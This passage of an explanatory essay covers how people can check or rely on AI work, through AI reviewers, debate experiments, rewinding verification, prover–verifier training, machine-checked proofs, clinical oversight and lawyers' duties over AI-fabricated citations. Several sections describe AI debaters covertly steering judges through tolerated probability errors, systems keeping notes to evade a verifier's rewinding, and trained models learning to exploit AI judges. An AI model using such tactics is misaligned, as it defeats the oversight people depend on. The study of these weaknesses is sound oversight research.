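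Pooling critics' objections also pools their false alarms, as happens when any one of several human reviewers can reject an output. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, and about seven per paper matched planted errors. Some of the other 44 may have identified real faults in the original papers, but nobody checked. Checking them at five minutes each would take a reviewer more than three and a half hours per paper. The eleven systems in Litvak's ranking made 3,641 comments in all, many of them presumably duplicates.

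Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, did check individual criticisms. In their study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. By a measure combining all three, 60.0% of the criticisms from an agent using GPT-5.2 were good, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than that human did, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. (The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged 8.8, so the AI reviewers may have benefited from leaving out their weaker points.)

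About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned, which is a good reason to add one AI reviewer. The case for adding several is weaker, because pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. Most of the incorrect AI criticisms came from poor knowledge of a subfield's methods, losing track of material across long papers and supplements, or exaggerating minor issues. A reviewer outside the subfield would have particular trouble spotting the errors about its methods.

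AI reviewers now miss very few planted bugs in benchmark programs. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), they accepted about 1% of buggy programs. Among 100 programs, 10 of them buggy, they would also reject 3.3 correct ones on average, or 5.3 when asked for an explanation and a fix. At the higher rate, if only one program in 100 were buggy, they would reject nearly six correct programs for every buggy one. But the developer could run the proposed fix against the program's tests. The explanation also identified the planted bug in nearly every correct rejection, according to the AI models that judged it.

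Using a different model as the critic reduces false alarms a little. *ACT as Human* (2025) had models look for wrong labels in sets of images. In three of the sets, the best alternative critic raised 4% to 13% fewer false alarms than GPT-4o did when it criticised its own labels. These figures use the best alternative for each task, so they overstate the advantage a user could count on.

These newer studies score the critics' output but don't measure whether it helps people make better decisions. Some evidence on people comes from a large randomised study at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, where AI feedback led reviewers to revise their reports and engage more with authors' replies. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) cites this study but argues that the hard part is now deciding which criticisms are justified. More revision improves reviews only if reviewers can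 tell when to add a criticism, such as one about a missing comparison they overlooked, and when to remove one, such as a mistaken claim that the data are flawed.

### Two debaters or one adviser

In an AI debate, two systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. If one debater hides a flaw in its argument, the other can win by exposing it, so the judge may only have to settle the point in dispute.

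Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that the experimenter assigns the adviser the wrong answer half the time. It also describes earlier work in which stronger advisers made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with them more often. Consultancy resembles ordinary chatbot use, except that nobody deliberately tells a chatbot to defend a wrong answer.

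*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both set-ups on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of two statements over three turns of at most 100 words each. They wrote simultaneously, so neither could reply to the other within a turn. Judges chose a statement before and after the debate. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

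| What human judges used | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the final score was 57.6%, and guessing would get 50%. The percentages imply about 90 judges in the debate group, too few to distinguish that score from chance. The larger pool, which included judges who later discussed the debate in groups, scored somewhat higher, at 61.3%. Debate seems to have corrected false beliefs without making people reliable judges of the subject.

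The judges' confidence was a useful guide to whether they were right, though. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence after the debate were right 75% of the time, but only 27.6% of judgements were that confident. Weighting votes by confidence gave the best result, and discussing the debate in a group didn't help. In *Looks Fine to Me*, by contrast, programmers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed a defect. Hearing an opposing argument may help people judge how much they don't know.

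An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found a similar pattern with claims about COVID-19. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. With the single adviser, accuracy fell most among judges who began with mainstream scientific views, from 63.4% to 55.9%.

AI judges benefited less consistently. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The researchers also formed panels of judges from copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and gave some copies false beliefs. In panels of three, a lone judge with the true belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the false belief adopted the right answer 17.7% of the time. This pattern reversed in panels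 made up of different models. An organisation that replaces the human judge with several copies of one model could therefore lose correct answers through discussion.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. In earlier experiments, it worked well when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, and less consistently when everyone had the same information. The statements in their own experiment depended on facts rather than long chains of reasoning, so the results are little evidence of whether debate would help someone review a complicated proof or financial model.

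### Two gaps in the theory of debate

Even if a debate leads to the right verdict, one debater may have influenced the judge in other ways. Suppose two AI systems debate whether a hospital's planned clinic would break even. The winner correctly argues that it would. Its figures are true, but many of them happen to show a rival clinic in a bad light. The hospital gets the right answer, but it may also think less of the rival than the full evidence would support.

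Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analyse this problem mathematically in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. In the protocol they study, one debater works through a long computation and states the probability of each step's result. The other debater can challenge any step, and the judge then samples that step repeatedly to check whether the stated probability is close enough. The judge has to tolerate small discrepancies because sampling only estimates the probability.

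A debater can exploit this tolerance by stating every probability slightly too high if some unrelated fact is true, and slightly too low if it is false. No single statement is far enough off to lose a challenge, and the verdict stays correct. But the transcript contains information about the unrelated fact, and the amount can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues measure only the amount of this information, not whether a human judge would notice it or change their mind.

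They propose looking for discrepancies that persist over several rounds. A probability may be slightly too high by accident once, but probably not fifty times in a row. This takes more work from the judge and addresses only this kind of steering. It wouldn't stop the debater in the hospital example from choosing which true figures to mention.

The protocol is also far from practical for a human judge. The number of samples it needs depends on a constant K, which limits how much small errors in the steps can change the final result. With K equal to 1, settling one challenge takes millions of samples. A computer can generate these when the step is itself a computation, but the theory also lets steps stand for human judgements, and no one could supply millions of those.

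Another weakness of debate is that its guarantees assume at least one debater will argue for the right answer. Two copies of a model that share a misconception might both argue for wrong answers. Guan, Kalai and colleagues avoid this assumption in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) by using only one AI system and restoring it to earlier saved states. Their method builds on work by Chen, Kalai and Xi from earlier in 2026.

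Suppose an AI system reaches a conclusion by combining thousands of answers from an outside source, such as a database or a panel of experts. The method requires the conclusion to be robust, which means it would stay the same if a small share of those answers changed. The check then works as follows:

1. The AI system fixes a complete list of the answers it used.
2. The verifier, which is a program, confirms that the conclusion follows from the list, using techniques from interactive proofs.
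3. The verifier picks entries at random and compares them with the outside source.
4. Before each question about the list, the verifier restores the AI system to its state just after it fixed the list.

If changing up to 5% of the answers can't alter the right conclusion, a list that supports a wrong conclusion must contain more than 5% false answers. Checking 59 random entries would then have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false answer. The fourth step prevents the AI system from adjusting later answers to fit earlier questions, because the restored system has no record of those questions. This protection fails if the system can keep notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore.

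In an experiment with a simple program that recognises handwritten digits, the verifier typically consulted the outside source about 76 times, even for a computation that used it 67 million times. Counting the verifier's other work, checking was faster than repeating the computation only when the computation used the source more than about seven million times.

The robustness condition is hard to meet. Guan and colleagues give the example of an AI system that reads hundreds of pages of company records to determine which laws the company has broken. The answer might depend on a single email, which random checks would probably miss, just as they would miss one conflict in a conference schedule. The method is better suited to conclusions that rest on many small pieces of evidence, such as an average.

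### Training models to write checkable solutions

A developer can also train the model that does the work to make its errors easier to find. In a prover–verifier game, one model (the prover) writes solutions, and a weaker model (the verifier) learns to tell which are correct. Training rewards the prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In the version by Kirchner and colleagues (2024), the prover also has a deceptive role, in which it is rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The verifier then learns from these solutions.

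Solutions that a weaker model can check may also be easier for people to check. Zhang and colleagues report that Kirchner's team found this with human raters working under time pressure. But rewarding a model for convincing a verifier can also teach it to exploit the verifier's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite a related 2026 experiment in which training through debate improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the AI judge.

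Training for checkability can also make a model less accurate, an effect known as the legibility tax. The prover has to learn both to solve the problem and to present a solution the verifier can follow, and these aims can conflict. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates them. One model solves the problem and doesn't change during training, while a second model learns to translate its solutions into a form easier to check. In the experiments, the solutions became more legible without losing accuracy.

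For the school's grade function, a translator might add a list of worked cases, including what happens to an average of 92.5. The list would have to describe what the code does. If the translator wrongly wrote that 92.5 becomes 93, anyone who read the list without running the function would miss the error. The researchers designed their game to reward faithful translations, but they have not yet measured how much the translations help human reviewers.

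Another approach trains a model to prove its answers to a verifier specified in advance. Zhang and colleagues describe the Self-Proving Models of Amit and colleagues (2025), in which this verifier queries the model about each answer. The verifier must be sound against any prover, so it protects the user even if the training fails. In that case, the model will be unable to prove some of its correct answers, and the user will have to check those another way. However, someone must first find a suitable verifier for the task, and nobody knows how to write one for strategic advice or a choice of scientific model.

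## When is it reasonable to rely on work one cannot check?

When nobody knows how to check an answer, the user still has to decide whether to act on it. People make the same decision whenever they follow a doctor's advice. Philosophers use the term "epistemic dependence" for holding a belief based on someone else's reasons.

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that a belief can be rational even if the believer could never understand the reasons for it. A patient can rationally accept a cardiologist's diagnosis if the patient has good reasons to think the cardiologist has good reasons for it. If rational belief required personal checking, people would become less rational as their society's knowledge grew, because each person could check less of it. Hardwig thought this was absurd. Experts depend on each other too. Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors, who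 measured 300,000 events to find the 47 they were looking for. Many co-authors of such a paper do not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

Hardwig also held that a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. In the physics paper, somebody measured each event. With AI-generated work, the chain may end at a model, and perhaps no person has the evidence. So Hardwig's argument shows that it can be rational to rely on reasons one can't follow, but not that an AI system is suitable to rely on. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts that people depend on experts but rejects Hardwig's view that the patient has no evidence for the diagnosis itself. If a reliable doctor's word is evidence, a reliable machine's output could be too, and the user then needs some way to tell whether the machine is reliable.

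### What a novice can find out

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence the novice could use. All five exist in some form for AI systems, but most are weaker.

| Kind of evidence | For a human expert | For an AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arguments | How well the expert answers a rival's objections | Easy to get, but models answer fluently whether or not they are right |
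| Agreement | Whether other experts independently reach the same view | Other models may agree because they make the same mistakes |
| Ratings by those who know the field | Degrees, licences and reputation | Benchmarks and outside evaluations, sometimes of an older version |
| Interests and biases | Who pays the expert | Who sells the system, and who paid for the tests |
| Track record | Past answers that turned out right | Potentially thousands of past answers, if somebody records the outcomes |

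A novice who can't follow two experts' arguments can still notice that one rebuts every point while the other rebuts none. Goldman thought this was some evidence of greater expertise, but warned that quick, smooth answers may only show skill in debating. That warning applies even more to language models. Carro and colleagues found that human judges of the models' debates were only a little more accurate than guessing.

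Agreement is also less useful than it looks. A guru's followers add nothing to the guru's opinion if they would repeat it whether it was true or false. Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement should change a novice's mind only to the extent that this ratio is greater than one:

P(second agrees | first is right) / P(second agrees | first is wrong).

If two of the earlier models are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are independent, the second agrees with the first on 90% of the questions the first gets right and 10% of those it gets wrong. Agreement is then 9 times as likely when the first model is right as when it is wrong, and it raises the chance that the first is right from 90% to 98.8%. If 60 of the mistakes are shared and the rest are independent, the second agrees on about 96% and 62% of those questions. Agreement is then only about 1.55 times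 as likely when the first model is right, and it raises the chance to 93.3%. Idrissi (2026), a mathematician, describes a sensible approach in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*. Idrissi asks two or three models to find faults in a proof and finds their objections useful, but does not count their agreement as independent confirmation.

A novice can often discover a source's financial interests more easily than its errors. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI company's account of its own product deserves similar caution.

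Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence of all. Novices can judge some track records themselves, because some answers that take expertise to give become easy to check later. It takes an astronomer to predict an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. A long track record is easier to build for an AI system than for a doctor, because testers can give one version of the system thousands of past cases with known outcomes, which no doctor would have time to work through.

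### Reliable but opaque

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, make the philosophical case for relying on a process because it is reliable. They call their view computational reliabilism and developed it for computer simulations, which often involve far more steps than anyone could follow. A process is epistemically opaque to people who don't know all of the steps that matter to its justification, and essentially opaque if no human could know them. Durán and Formanek argue that scientists can still be justified in believing a simulation's results if the process that produced them is reliable, and they name four sources of evidence for this:

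- verification and validation, which usually means checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results fit observations (a narrower sense of "verification" than the one used so far)
- robustness analysis, which tests whether the result survives changes in the assumptions
- the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- expert knowledge.

They think much of this applies to other uses of computers too, if there are suitable ways to establish reliability. A user can compare a language model's answers with known ones, ask the same question in several ways, and record the results. Expert knowledge is harder to apply to a language model. Someone who builds a simulation of the fish in a lake chooses its equations and can say that they leave out the limit on food, but nobody chose the rules a language model uses to forecast the same fish. The case for relying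 on the language model therefore depends more on its track record.

### The dispute over unread proofs

Mathematicians argued about this question in the autumn of 2026, after AI systems began to produce important proofs that no one had read. The Riemann hypothesis is the most extreme case. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Levent Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code on November 20, along with a four-page note that did not contain the proof. Alpöge had worked with Anthropic's Claude, and wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument. Within about a day, dozens of people had rebuilt the proof on their own machines. By then, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, two organisations that support Lean and its library, had also certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

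In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede hold that a proof has to be shareable and intelligible. In their view, what makes a proof special is that it gives readers a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because they can in principle check the whole proof themselves.

A Lean proof meets part of this requirement quite well. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the check, and a very patient person could confirm any single step by hand. But the proof lacks ideas that a reader can grasp and pass on. Some human proofs have also been too large for one person to check. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* notes that the original classification of the finite simple groups is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and no referee ever read the whole. Mathematicians announced it complete in 1983, but one case remained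 open until 2004.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman calls it "basically an appeal to authority" to believe a result because Lean has verified it. Friedman believes such results, but claims to know they are true only after studying them and becoming personally convinced. For example, people who try to picture a straight line meeting a circle at three points soon convince themselves that it can't, an experience that a certificate doesn't give them.

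Friedman's description fits someone who reads in a press release that Lean has accepted a proof. That person depends on whoever ran the check, much as Hardwig's patient depends on the cardiologist. The description fits less well when someone runs several checkers personally, which is more like relying on a measuring instrument. Friedman's standard for knowledge is also very strict. By that standard, few of the 99 physicists knew the result of their own experiment, and mathematicians don't know many of the theorems they use.

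DeMillo and Lipton (2026) go further in *The Industrialization of Noise*. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that proof is a social process, in which people come to accept a theorem by reading, criticising, generalising and using it. They now argue that an unreadable machine proof "fails to function as a proof at all", since it conveys only a single bit, verified or not verified. They also object to OpenAI's release of 722 papers at once, because such papers take almost no effort to generate but a great deal of human attention to assess. They challenge AI companies to choose one result and send someone to an American Mathematical Society meeting to explain it and take questions.

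Their point about which results are worth people's time is strong, and most of those 722 papers may never deserve a careful reading. But it doesn't help establish which results are true, and neither does the proposed test. Alpöge says he could have struggled with audience questions on November 21, when the theorem was no longer in doubt.

### Using a result before anyone understands it

The usual reply is that truth and understanding are separate goods, and a proof can provide one without the other. Computational Complexity's *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026) lists both among the purposes of proofs. Idrissi thinks that knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable even when the proof isn't illuminating, but would not consider the work finished until someone could explain why the statement is true.

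Alpöge's code also proves a generalised form of the hypothesis. In 1976, Gary Miller published a fast primality test that is always right if the generalised hypothesis holds. The proof therefore guarantees the test's results, and a programmer can use the test without knowing why the hypothesis is true.

*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* calls what remains an "understanding debt". People still have to understand the proof, because otherwise they can't apply its methods to the next problem. This debt resembles comprehension debt in software but is less dangerous, because code that nobody understands may be wrong, whereas the theorem is true even before anyone can explain it.

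There are some signs that mathematicians can come to understand such proofs later. Five days after the release, a rewritten version proved the same theorems in 112,827 lines, about 1/150 of the original length. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) suggests that many unreadable proofs may have shorter equivalents that are easier to understand. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) found that AI proofs differ from human ones more often as propositions become more complex, but that the differences are partly predictable, so readers may be able to get used to them. However, a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

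Older computer proofs left people with less to work out than AI proofs do. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that the 1976 proof of the four colour theorem followed a human strategy and used the computer to go through the cases. Even a readable version of an AI proof would not give people everything they gain from finding a proof themselves. The mathematician Tao (2025) observes that researchers also learn from their failed attempts and from comparing strategies.

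This reply works well in mathematics because a proof checker can separately establish that a result is true, provided the formal statement means what people think it means. A diagnosis or a business plan has no such checker, so someone who relies on either without understanding it must depend mainly on the system's track record.

### What a track record leaves out

A system's record is evidence only about the kinds of case it includes. The school's grade function had a perfect record for a term, but no student had an average of 92.5, so the record didn't show how the function would handle one. Idrissi makes a related point about models, which may perform differently after an update, on a different subject, or on problems that a new workflow selects. A doctor's abilities usually change slowly, while a company can replace a model overnight under the same name. Idrissi therefore wants independent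 audits to continue even after a system has proved reliable, because they maintain the evidence that people's trust is based on.

Testing can miss rare failures even if nothing changes. When testers find no failures in n cases, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 of an AI system's recommendations and finds no fatal error. The true rate could still be almost 3 in 1,000. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000, the hospital would need about 300,000 cases without a fatal error, and it would need to be sure of noticing any that occurred. If its auditors caught errors only as often as the junior clinicians did (15.8%), it would need about 1.9 million cases.

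For some work, nobody ever finds out which answers were right. A hospital that opens a second clinic never learns what would have happened without it. Medical records can have a similar gap. A mole that a physician removes goes to a laboratory, but if an AI system judges a mole harmless and the physician leaves it in place, the physician may not learn for years whether it was cancerous.

Testers often fill such gaps with expert opinion, as Lane and colleagues did. If agreement with the experts counts as being right, the AI gets no credit when it is right and they are wrong, so such a record could never show that the AI had become better than the experts.

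### When the AI is better than its reviewer

Even a user who has good reason to rely on an AI system might want a person to review its answers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. They expressed the differences in standard deviations to compare experiments that used different scales.

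| People and AI together, compared with | Difference |
| --- | --- |
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone, over all experiments | −0.23 |
| People alone, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI alone, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

On average, AI helped people, but people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In two tasks from one set of experiments, the AI alone was right 73% of the time. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

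Simple arithmetic shows why a reviewer finds it harder to help as the AI improves. Suppose the AI is right in a proportion *a* of cases, and the reviewer corrects a proportion *k* of its wrong answers but spoils a proportion *f* of its right ones. The review improves accuracy only if

(1 − a)k > af.

A reviewer who corrects 40% of the wrong answers from an AI that is right 73% of the time can overrule up to about 15% of its right answers before doing more harm than good. The limit falls to 2.1% if the AI is right 95% of the time, and to 0.4% if it is right 99% of the time. The loss comes from overruling correct answers. A reviewer who accepts everything changes nothing, so automation bias alone can waste the reviewer's time but can't make the combination less accurate than the AI.

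Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis used older kinds of AI, but newer results are similar. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations, or by 0.20 after the researchers excluded outliers. People with AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, but this comparison was exploratory and doesn't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

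AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for this analysis, so its readers also rely on work that nobody has fully checked. An AI agent built on another company's model rechecked the numbers from 30 papers and found no incorrect means, standard deviations or sample sizes. By the 3/n rule, up to about 10% of the papers could still contain such an error. The close match with the 2024 result is more reassuring, because people compiled that result from almost entirely different studies.

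### The debate in medicine

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that physicians who oversee AI may soon make care worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes their evidence, including the 2024 meta-analysis and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, where teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. In one comparison, OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. The essay attributes the harm partly to algorithm aversion, which is strongest among highly trained experts and leads people to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate.

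The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians hold that AI should support physicians and not replace them. Goldman's advice to look at interests doesn't settle the matter, because both sides have them. One of the essay's authors runs an AI health company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI. The two associations represent physicians, whose work is at stake.

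The essay's evidence is weaker than its main claim suggests. Most of it comes from simulated examinations, as the authors acknowledge. In another comparison they cite, the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Current systems may well be better than physicians at diagnosing written cases, but a physician in a clinic can also examine the patient and notice something that nobody typed into the system. A reviewer with information the AI lacks can correct it without being better at diagnosis in general.

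Average accuracy also treats all errors alike. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very harmful errors, even if the AI is more accurate on average. Suppose an AI system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and two of the errors are life-threatening and each do 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one. If an ordinary error counts as one unit of harm, the total is 248 units. A reviewer who prevents one of the life-threatening errors but adds 11 ordinary ones raises the number of errors to 60 and reduces the harm to 159 units. However, real reviewers may not be good at catching the dangerous errors, and the junior clinicians' results are not encouraging.

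A hospital could therefore ask physicians to decide the cases where they have information the system lacks, and otherwise let them overrule it only when they suspect a dangerous error. Physicians could later audit a random sample of the remaining cases against patient outcomes. The audit would keep the system's track record up to date without overturning correct answers, though it would come too late for patients who had been misdiagnosed.

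## What must a professional do before signing AI-assisted work?

Lawyers, physicians and auditors can't decide entirely for themselves how far to rely on an AI system, because signing work carries professional duties. Those duties could require them to know that the work is right, or to be able to show why. These requirements differ because a system's long track record may make its answer almost certain without explaining it, and a carefully documented argument may still reach a wrong conclusion.

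A lawyer must look into the law before citing it, a physician must be able to justify a decision, and an auditor must leave written evidence that another auditor could follow, but none of them has to be certain.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Lori Will, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, set out the usual US rule in *Leiske v. Kidd* (2026). By signing a filing, a lawyer certifies that existing law supports the filing's legal arguments, to the best of the lawyer's belief after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". This is the court's Rule 11, and the federal Rule 11 is very similar. The rule allows mistakes about the law, but it requires the lawyer to have made a reasonable effort to check.

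In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA) applied an older duty, competence, to AI in its Formal Opinion 512. Vaquill, a legal data company, quotes the central passage. Lawyers may breach their duty of competence if they use what an AI tool writes without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review". The ABA did not fix an amount of checking. According to LawSites' *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024), the right amount depends on the tool and the task. (The opinion is advice, and each state's own rules bind its lawyers.)

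The ABA also suggested that a lawyer's good experience with a tool may justify checking it less. A critic in the National Law Review calls this inconsistent, because the same opinion describes these tools as "a rapidly moving target", and a tool that worked last week may have changed since. This is a strong objection to relying on personal impressions, but a weaker one to relying on a measured error rate for the current version, which few lawyers have. A tool from a respected supplier still needs checking. In *United States v. Farris*, where a lawyer had used CoCounsel, a research product sold to law firms, the Sixth Circuit warned in April 2026 that even tools from trusted legal providers carry a risk of errors.

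Some courts have written more specific rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a new state rule requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited". The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered making lawyers certify that a human had checked any AI-generated text, but decided its existing rules were enough.

### Real cases cited for invented law

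In the first well-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a brief cited seven decisions that did not exist. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod of the Fifth Circuit observes that the problem is now often false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. The brief in *Fletcher* had 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. It cited one earlier decision as reversing a penalty that the decision had upheld.

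The lawyer first told the court that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges reviewed the case summaries on the free websites she later named and found none of the false quotations there. They concluded that AI had written most or all of the brief and that she had not checked it. They fined her $2,500 and wrote that the penalty would probably have been smaller if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming.

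In *Leiske*, the lawyer who signed the brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, he used an AI search tool to help draft it, left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed it without checking them himself. After the other side pointed out invented quotations, he filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions. It still cited one case for the principle that people who run an organisation usually share its financial interests, although that case was about using company funds for personal benefit.

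Will wrote that a lawyer can't discharge the duty to check by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". She also ordered him to explain whether he had personally read the decisions before filing the correction. So a signer who has a reviewer must still do some of the checking personally. In November 2026 the court made him pay $2,500 himself. It spared the firm, which had a policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. His clients had won the dispute months earlier, so the penalty was for the missing check, not a wrong result.

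Other penalties vary widely. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal court in Alabama disqualified a lawyer who had submitted unchecked AI citations, and called the conduct "recklessness in the extreme". Vaquill reports that in *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026) the Ninth Circuit fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026) reports that the Tenth Circuit fined a lawyer $1,000 and referred her to the disciplinary authorities. She had admitted using AI for a brief that cited several nonexistent cases.

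These penalties seem to depend at least as much on what lawyers say afterwards as on the kind of error. The judges in both *Lnu* and *Fletcher* wrote that more openness might have led to a lighter penalty. Lawyers owe courts a duty of candour, which forbids misleading them. A false account of where an invented quotation came from is usually deliberate, while the quotation itself may have got into the brief through carelessness.

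### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps AI Hallucination Cases, a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-generated falsehoods in filings. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gave the total as 2,334 on November 23, 2026.

Many of these cases don't involve lawyers. In October, when the total was 2,184, Vaquill counted 1,492 cases from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them, and lawyers for 587. The database recorded a professional sanction in only 116 of the lawyers' cases, since it also includes warnings and orders to explain.

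Elrod wrote in February that the problem was getting worse, but Robert's figures for 2026 suggest the opposite, with 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI tools for the decline and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. Part of the decline may disappear as older cases are added to the database. It grew by 150 cases between October 10 and November 23, more than the fourth quarter's total, so some of the new entries were probably older decisions.

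A real fall in invented citations wouldn't show that briefs were becoming sound, either, because other errors are harder to find.

| What is wrong | Example | How a reviewer can find it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The case does not exist | The seven decisions in *Mata* | Search for the case |
| The quotation does not exist | The 16 quotations in *Fletcher* | Search the text it supposedly comes from |
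| The case exists but does not support the claim | The decision on company funds in *Leiske* | Read the decision |
| The citations are accurate but the argument is wrong | A brief that overlooks a more recent decision against it | Research the question again |

The searches in the first two rows take minutes, but the check in the last row may take as much work as writing the brief. The new state rule requires that authorities exist and be cited accurately. It does not cover the kind of error in the last row, and none of the rulings above was based on one.

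The duty of candour gives limited protection against such errors. Under the ABA's model rules, a lawyer must tell the court about directly opposing authority from the controlling jurisdiction, but only if the lawyer knows of it. A lawyer who leaves the research to an AI system may never learn that such authority exists. Missing it could still be a failure of competence, but the brief would look much like any other weak brief, and a judge would have no particular reason to suspect AI.

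### What a physician has to justify

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US physicians, published a policy on AI in April 2024. Ashoo quotes its statement that the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should be accountable for any harm. The federation accepted that physicians may be unable to explain precisely how a complex system reached its recommendation, but they must still interpret the recommendation and justify their decision.

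These two positions are compatible, because physicians can justify a decision without knowing how the model reached its advice. If an AI system recommends that a patient stop taking a blood thinner before an operation, the physician must be able to say how much bleeding the operation usually causes, how likely this patient is to develop a clot, and what the guidelines recommend. Physicians already prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective.

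The policy is harder to apply when the system's track record is the only reason available. An AI system might mark a scan as probable cancer when the physician can see nothing unusual. A good record on similar scans would justify ordering another test, which does little harm if the system is wrong, but it might not justify surgery. The physician would be giving a reason in both cases, but it would be a reason to trust the system, not a medical finding.

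Ashoo doubts that physicians have time to do all the checking their responsibility implies, because deciding whether several studies together support a recommendation for one patient may require reconstructing the whole argument. Ashoo cites a 2026 study of medical assessments by GPT-5 and two older OpenAI models, in which evidence supported only 60% to 65% of what the models wrote. The planted-error experiments also showed that physicians often miss errors even when they check.

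In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommended that hospitals take on part of the task by testing AI tools before using them and monitoring them afterwards. The guidance is voluntary, but hospitals that follow it could give physicians error rates for their own patients, which no physician could collect alone.

### What an auditor's file has to show

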